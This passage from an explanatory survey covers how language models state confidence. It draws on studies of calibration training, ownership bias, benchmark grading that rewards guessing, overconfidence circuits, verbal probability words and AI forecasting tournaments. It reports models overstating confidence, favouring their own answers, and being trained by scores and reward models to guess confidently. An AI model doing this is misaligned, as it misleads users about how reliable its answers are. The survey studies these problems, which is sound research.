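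Cacioli tried to train the model to state confidence that matched how often it answered correctly. The model answered each of 2,000 other questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli's preregistered plan used only the questions where the most common answer was correct, to avoid teaching the model falsehoods. This left 1,107 questions, almost all with a target of 95%. After training, the model gave 95% confidence regardless of the question, and its accuracy fell by almost 8 percentage points.

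Cacioli then trained the model on all 2,000 questions, including those it usually got wrong. It then gave 5% confidence about half the time and 95% the other half, and a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 77% of the time. But answers given 95% confidence were right only 77.1% of the time, and those given 5% were right 22.3%. Accuracy was again about 8 points lower than before training. This was an unplanned follow-up on one small model, so it needs replication.

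The numbers may have been so extreme because of how models produce text. About 85% of the training questions had a target of either 5% or 95%. If a new question resembles a group in which 77% had the high target and 23% the low one, the sensible confidence is about 74%, the average target. But Cacioli had the model output its most probable text, which would be "95%". A network can therefore represent its uncertainty correctly in its token probabilities but lose it when it turns them into a single number.

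### Chat training and ownership

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it to follow instructions and hold conversations. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models before and after this chat training, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They measured confidence using the token probabilities of the four answer letters. Chat training raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points on average but raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.13. For the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.11. Adding the usual chat format, with separate turns for user and assistant, raised it to 0.14.

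They also showed each model the same answer both as its own earlier reply and as part of the user's message. Average confidence was higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, by 16 to 27 points depending on how they asked for confidence. They call this ownership bias. In a smaller test, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 8 to 22 points. This bias may also help explain the poor result for Claude Sonnet 4 in the table above, because the prompt in that test told the models that the supplied answers were their own.

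The researchers asked separately how confident the models were in each of a question's four options. When the options appeared as the model's own replies, the four confidence levels added up to between 198% and 315% on average, instead of 100%. At the upper end, this is an average confidence of 79% in statements of which only one in four was true.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking how likely it is to be right. This lowers the ECE without any new training, but the totals were still 135% to 243%. It also seems to work mainly by lowering confidence in all answers, since the models' confidence in correct and incorrect answers overlapped heavily whether or not the answers were presented as the user's.

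### Why training rewards confident answers

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models give wrong answers instead of admitting ignorance. Part of the explanation concerns rare facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern, so a model can know only those it has read. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model that always answers should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, by the reasoning behind Good–Turing smoothing. When the researchers asked a DeepSeek model three times for the birthday of one of the paper's authors, it gave three different wrong dates.

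This accounts for mistakes but not for overconfidence. A calibrated model could spread its probability over all 365 dates, and the three conflicting answers suggest that the DeepSeek model did something similar. Grading is the other part of the explanation. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" scores, so developers who optimize for these scores end up with models that always guess.

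Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points, and with 99.9% it costs 999. This would discourage guessing, but it rewards only the decision to answer, so a model could follow the rule perfectly and still state 100% for every answer it gives. Training stated confidence takes a reward that depends on it, as in Damani and colleagues' experiments.

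Training on human preferences can make a model's confidence less well calibrated. Developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train a second network (the reward model) to predict those choices, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Leng and colleagues, which found that reward models often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct.

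Preference training can also push token probabilities to extremes. Its standard form penalizes the model for moving away from the base model, with a strength β. At the optimum, the odds between two answers are

base model's odds × e^(d/β)

where d is the difference between their rewards. Suppose the base model is split 60 to 40 between two answers, the first has a reward 0.5 higher, and β is 0.1. The odds go from 1.5 to 1 to about 223 to 1, so the first answer's probability rises from 60% to 99.6%. Bayes' rule has the same form, with a likelihood ratio in place of the exponential. But here the multiplier comes from what people like to read, and it counts as evidence only as far as they prefer true answers.

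### A circuit for overconfidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a network that raise its stated confidence. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the correct one and left the rest of the text unchanged. In some cases the model's confidence fell sharply, even though the answer was now right. The researchers used these cases to trace which components had raised confidence in the wrong answer.

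A small group of components in the middle and later layers produced most of the effect, and these components were largely the same across different sets of questions. Removing 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections between components cut the network's preference for high over low confidence ratings by 74% to 79% in these cases.

Zhao and colleagues then altered the activity of ten components while the models rated their confidence. On one trivia set, this cut Llama's ECE from 0.57 to as little as 0.02. But the setting that reached 0.02 had a Brier loss of 0.161, while a milder one had a higher ECE of 0.06 and a lower Brier loss of 0.146. If 20% of the answers were right, giving 20% confidence every time would also produce a Brier loss of 0.16, so the ECE of 0.02 may come from a model that gives much the same low confidence each time.

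The circuit shows where these small models inflate their confidence, but not why training produced it. Miao and Ungar report a related result in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026). The networks they studied represent how likely an answer is to be correct and how much confidence to state along perpendicular directions, so either can change without the other.

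### What "unlikely" means

Most users get words such as "unlikely" instead of a percentage. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to convert 11 such expressions into numbers and compared the results with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and matched their numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave most of the others higher numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%.

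If a model uses "unlikely" for the same probabilities it assigns when interpreting the word, readers will think the risk is smaller than the model's own estimate. A patient who reads that side effects are unlikely, for example, may feel safer than that estimate justifies. The gap seemed slightly larger for negative words such as "unlikely" and "improbable" than for positive ones, but the evidence was weak. The study compared models only with people's usage and did not check how often events labeled unlikely by models actually happen.

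The models were in some ways more consistent than people. Their numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to about 96%, compared with 85% for people. Petridis and colleagues also had each model turn a number into a word and later turn the word back into a number. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 percentage points on average, but four of the smaller models did worse than they would have by always answering 50.

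Even a model that uses these words exactly as people do can't express an extreme probability with them. "Almost certain" can describe both 97% and 99.9999%, although the chance of being wrong is 30,000 times as high at 97%.

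## Observations of released models: forecasts of events not yet seen

Asking a model to forecast next month's inflation or Saturday's match tests its beliefs about something nobody has observed yet, unlike trivia and exam questions, which cover settled facts. These forecasts can soon be checked against the outcome. The test works only if the model could not have learned the outcome before answering.

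### Keeping the outcome from the model

The safest method is to ask a model about events that haven't happened yet. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, notes that this removes the risk that the model saw the answers in its training data. However, it can take weeks or months to learn the outcomes.

Backtesting is faster than waiting for events to resolve. Researchers ask a model about events that resolved after its training data ended and hide all later news. The main weakness is that the search engine can still return some of that news. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. A model forecasting whether Alphabet's stock will reach $190 by December 2024 may search for "Google stock price analysis" and find an article reporting that it did. Date filters miss some of these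 articles because websites update old pages. The paper estimates that 1.65% of the system's search results leaked later information. Removing every suspicious result raised the Brier loss only from 0.1159 to 0.1161.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier score when models pretended not to know the outcome.

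### Splitting the Brier score

In Allan Murphy's 1973 version of the formula for the Brier loss, which groups similar forecasts into bins, miscalibration is known as reliability, discrimination as resolution and the difficulty of the questions as uncertainty:

Brier loss = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between a bin's forecast and the frequency of events in that bin. Resolution is the average squared gap between that frequency and the overall frequency. Uncertainty is the loss from always forecasting the overall frequency.

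Suppose a forecaster says 60% for half of the events and 40% for the rest. Events in the first group happen 80% of the time, and those in the second happen 20% of the time. Reliability is 0.2² = 0.04, resolution is 0.3² = 0.09 and uncertainty is 0.25, so the loss is 0.04 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.20. This forecaster separates the two groups well but stays too close to 50%. Changing every 60% to 80% and every 40% to 20% removes the reliability term and lowers the loss to 0.16. Resolution stays at 0.09 because changing the numbers doesn't make the forecaster better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

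### Prophet Arena

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on Prophet Arena, a benchmark of live questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Traders on Kalshi buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 80 cents suggests a probability of about 80%. The results cover 1,367 events that resolved before October 11, 2025, 76% of which were sports events. Every model received the same news summaries and the current market prices. Yang and colleagues excluded forecasts made in the three hours before an event resolved, when quick access to news matters more than reasoning.

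| Forecaster | Brier loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 |

The difference between GPT-5 and the market is within the margin of error. OpenAI's o3, the best calibrated of the 23 models, was almost always right when it gave a probability below 10% or above 90%. The worst calibrated model did much worse in those ranges.

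Most models gave extreme probabilities less often than traders did. When an event happened, the models had usually given it a lower probability than the market had. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave a probability near 100% even when the market price was almost $1, while GPT-5 and Grok 4 followed the market more closely. Yang and colleagues call this conservatism. But their comparison covers only events that happened, for which a higher probability always looks better in hindsight, so it can't show whether the models were too cautious. The models' lower ECE suggests that some of the caution was justified.

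### Three thousand Polymarket questions

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, September 2026) tested six models without access to news or market prices. The models saw only the text of 3,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket and gave a probability for each. On the roughly half of the questions that resolved after June 2025, the four Claude models had Brier losses between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with 0.216 for always forecasting the overall frequency of yes. Qwen2.5 32B, an older open model, did about as well as that constant forecast, and its 7-billion-parameter version did worse.

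The June 2025 boundary doesn't rule out leakage for every model. Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data runs to January 2026, and about 490 of the 1,152 later questions it answered had resolved by then. The overlap doesn't seem to have helped much, since its loss was slightly higher than that of Sonnet 4.5, which has an earlier cutoff.

For Anthropic's Opus, the loss of 0.193 on later questions consists of 0.012 for reliability, minus 0.034 for resolution, plus 0.215 for uncertainty. Perfect calibration would therefore have lowered the loss only to 0.181. The larger problem was that the forecasts didn't separate likely events from unlikely ones well, which is unsurprising without news. Li and colleagues describe the Claude models as converging on the same hedged predictions, because the models' errors on later questions were strongly correlated (0.75, compared with 0.53 on earlier ones). But correlated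 errors are weak evidence of hedging, because models that shared overconfident mistakes would also have them.

Scores varied more between topics than between Claude models. Opus 4.1 had a loss of 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sports, while Opus 4.6 had 0.229 and 0.208. There were only 34 geopolitical questions, so a few surprises could account for much of the gap between the two models on that topic. Topics also differ in difficulty. Polymarket usually divides a day's possible high temperature into 7 to 11 ranges, of which one wins. If most of the weather questions were of this kind, always answering 11% would have scored about 0.10, which is better than the Claude models' weather losses of 0.12 to 0.17. These losses also don't show on which topics the models were too extreme, because the Brier score gets worse when forecasts are too cautious as well as when they are too extreme.

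### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and a program generates the other half from data such as stock prices and economic statistics. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in October 2025 the best model had a Brier loss of 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081.

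By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, combines several models with repeated searches. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between its score and the superforecasters' 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%, so a modest human lead over them is plausible.

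The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, on different questions. To compare forecasters across questions, the Institute estimates how hard each question was, and it warns that this method becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and update do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the result, but the limited discussion and updating still weaken the comparison.

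A model's forecast of 2% may reflect traders' judgment more than its own, because the benchmark's standard prompts include a market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. Without that price, the benchmark's own baseline models did little better than always forecasting 50%. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analyzed 527 entries as of August 2026 and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the due date. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of comparisons, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

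Half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0 or 100%, and the average entry did worst relative to the market on these questions. If a price of 2% is right, a model that forecasts 10% adds 0.0064 to its expected loss on each such question. Alur and colleagues also found that models' forecasts on ForecastBench were too close to 50%. Models often gave 60% to an event with a true probability of 85%. They also gave 95% to outcomes that were already certain, on the grounds that "unexpected things might happen". Alur and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences causes this.

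Other tests found overconfidence instead. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lukas Nel in which leading models were systematically overconfident on 300 Kalshi questions and mostly scored worse than always predicting the base rate. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) also found stated forecasts too extreme. Access to news may explain part of the difference. On 64 live questions, Bridgewater's system had a Brier loss of 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it. Always answering 50% gives a loss of 0.25, so without search the system must often have been confidently wrong. The experiment with five scoring rules showed that the training reward matters too.

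### AI forecasters and people

Metaculus matched a team of its best human forecasters against a team of the best bots in four quarterly tournaments, from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025. The humans won all four, and their lead was largest in the last. In May 2026 they were still ahead of every individual bot on the Metaculus leaderboard.

On September 5, 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the contest lasted only four months. Scoring rewarded forecasts that were closest to the truth for longest,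 which may favor programs that can check the news at any hour.

Comparisons with markets are less one-sided. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) backtested AI agents using search results screened by date, and several were as accurate as Polymarket's prices. On a harder set of 1,610 forecasts from a prediction market, Bridgewater's system had a loss of 0.126, compared with 0.111 for the market. A weighted average of the two had a loss of 0.106, so the system's forecasts contained some information that the market price lacked.

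The best AI systems are about as good as top human forecasters at short-term questions with clear answers, and perhaps slightly better. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reaches a similar conclusion, but reports that experts still consider AI worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, notes that AI agents are still sometimes too confident.

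Superforecasters can give more extreme probabilities than AI systems or markets. Before the US Federal Reserve's meeting in September 2025, Good Judgment's forecasters gave a rate cut 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and an AI system dipped below 90%. The Fed cut rates, so the 100% forecast earned the best possible score, and Good Judgment presents it as a success. But one correct forecast can't show whether the 100% was justified or lucky.

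### Pulling forecasts in

If events that a forecaster puts at 90% happen only 75% of the time, the forecasts need to move inwards. Platt scaling, a common correction, changes the log-odds of each forecast by a fixed formula:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Engineers choose a and b to fit past forecasts. When a = 0, this is temperature scaling with b in place of 1/T. Setting b above 1 then moves forecasts away from 50%, while b = 0.5 turns odds of 9 to 1 (90%) into 3 to 1 (75%).

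Moving a forecast towards 50% is often the wrong correction. Suppose that 5% of startups of some kind go public within five years, and a model gives one of them a 2% chance. Halving the log-odds raises this to 12.5%, more than twice the base rate. The constant a makes it possible to move the forecast halfway towards the base rate instead, again in log-odds, which gives 3.2%.

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* describes a small calibrator that corrects overconfident forecasts. It achieved better Brier scores than both ordinary Platt scaling and two models trained specifically for forecasting. A simpler way to keep forecasts away from the extremes is to cap them, for example at 2% and 98%. In a Metaculus survey of bot makers from fall 2025, 38% of the prize winners used a cap, and those who did tended to score higher. The survey can't establish that caps caused the higher scores, but they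 could plausibly help by limiting the damage from a known error. Bots sometimes mistake an open question for a resolved one and give a near-certain forecast, and one such mistake can erase a season's gains.

### Pushing pooled forecasts out

Suppose a regulator approves half of all new drugs. One forecaster has seen only the laboratory results for a drug, a second only the patient trial, and a third only the factory inspection. Each forecasts an 80% chance of approval. Since the odds started even, each forecaster's evidence favors approval by 4 to 1. If the three pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, someone who had seen all of them would reach odds of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or 98.5%. The average of the three forecasts is still 80%, because averaging doesn't combine the evidence behind them.

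If three forecasters each give a drug an 80% chance of approval after reading the same report, they have only one piece of evidence between them, and the pooled forecast should be 80%. If their evidence is independent, the pooled forecast also depends on the base rate. If the regulator approves 80% of drugs, none of them has found evidence that changes the odds, and the pooled forecast should stay at 80%. If it approves 90%, each has found evidence *against* approval, enough to lower the odds from 9:1 to 4:1, and the three pieces of evidence together lower the probability to 44%. Pooling should therefore move the forecast further from the shared base rate, not necessarily further from 50%.

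Forecasters call the outward correction extremizing. Bridgewater's researchers tested a standard formula for n forecasts:

pooled log-odds = (d/n) × (sum of the n log-odds)

With d = 1, this is a simple average, which suits forecasters who all have the same evidence. With d = n, it adds up the evidence, which suits independent evidence and a base rate of 50%. Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden proposed d = √3, or about 1.73, in 2022.

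| Average forecast | After extremizing with d = √3 |
|---|---|
| 60% | 66.9% |
| 80% | 91.7% |
| 95% | 99.4% |
| 99% | 99.97% |

Ten runs of one AI model are less independent than three separate experts because they share the same training, though each run searches separately and finds somewhat different evidence. Extremizing their combined forecast therefore helps mainly if each run's forecast tends to be too close to 50%.

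Platt scaling did help Bridgewater's system. On 498 ForecastBench questions, a single run had a Brier loss of 0.1182, and averaging ten runs reduced it to 0.1140. Platt scaling the average with b = √3 lowered the loss further, to 0.1076. A correction fitted to a different set of questions lowered it only to 0.1104, so the right amount of correction doesn't carry over well. Most of the gain came from forecasts between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%. Platt scaling also improved the superforecasters' median forecasts, with a best b of 1.72, which suggests that those forecasts were also too close to 50%.

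Metaculus applied Platt scaling to bots' forecasts from two tournaments and improved their Brier loss by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* doesn't state whether the scaling moved the forecasts towards 50% or away from it. A developer can also use both extremizing and capping, for example by extremizing a forecast of 70% and capping one of 99.9%. Neither correction makes related forecasts consistent with each other.

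### Where the record runs out

Extremizing works in the middle of the probability scale, but that is little evidence that it works near 0 or 1. With b = √3, a forecast of 1% becomes 0.035%, or about one in 2,900. If 1% was right, the new forecast is almost 29 times too low, but it adds less than 0.0001 to the expected Brier loss, too little for any benchmark to detect.

Few events forecast at 1% happen, so even a long record gives only a rough estimate of their true rate. If five of 500 such events happen, that rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.3%. Prophet Arena's 1,367 events contain 72,136 yes-or-no markets, about 53 per event, but many of these are linked, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent markets would. For example, when one team wins a championship, all the other teams' markets resolve to "no".

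Market prices are also unreliable substitutes for true probabilities near 0 and 1. *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, October 2026) examined bets on the daily high temperature in ten cities. Six hours before the hottest part of the day, temperature ranges priced between 75 and 95 cents won about 10 percentage points less often than their prices implied. Two days ahead, ranges priced below 10 cents were too expensive by about 0.9 points, a large relative error for a contract that costs 2 or 3 cents. Racetrack bettors, by contrast, tend to underestimate favorites' chances, so no single correction suits every market. A model that copies the price of a favorite in these weather markets would be overconfident, and one that Yang and colleagues would call conservative might be right.

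These tournaments include no questions about universal laws, because every question needs a date by which someone can settle it. "Will anyone photograph a white raven this month?" qualifies, but "Are all ravens black?" could only ever resolve to "no". Forecasts on the first question also don't determine a probability for the second. A forecaster who gives the photograph a 0.1% chance every month would score very well after ten years without one. If the months are independent, those forecasts imply an 11% chance of at least one photograph in that time. A photograph would refute the law that all ravens are black, so the forecaster's probability for the law can be at most 89%. It could be anywhere below that, because white ravens may exist that nobody photographs.
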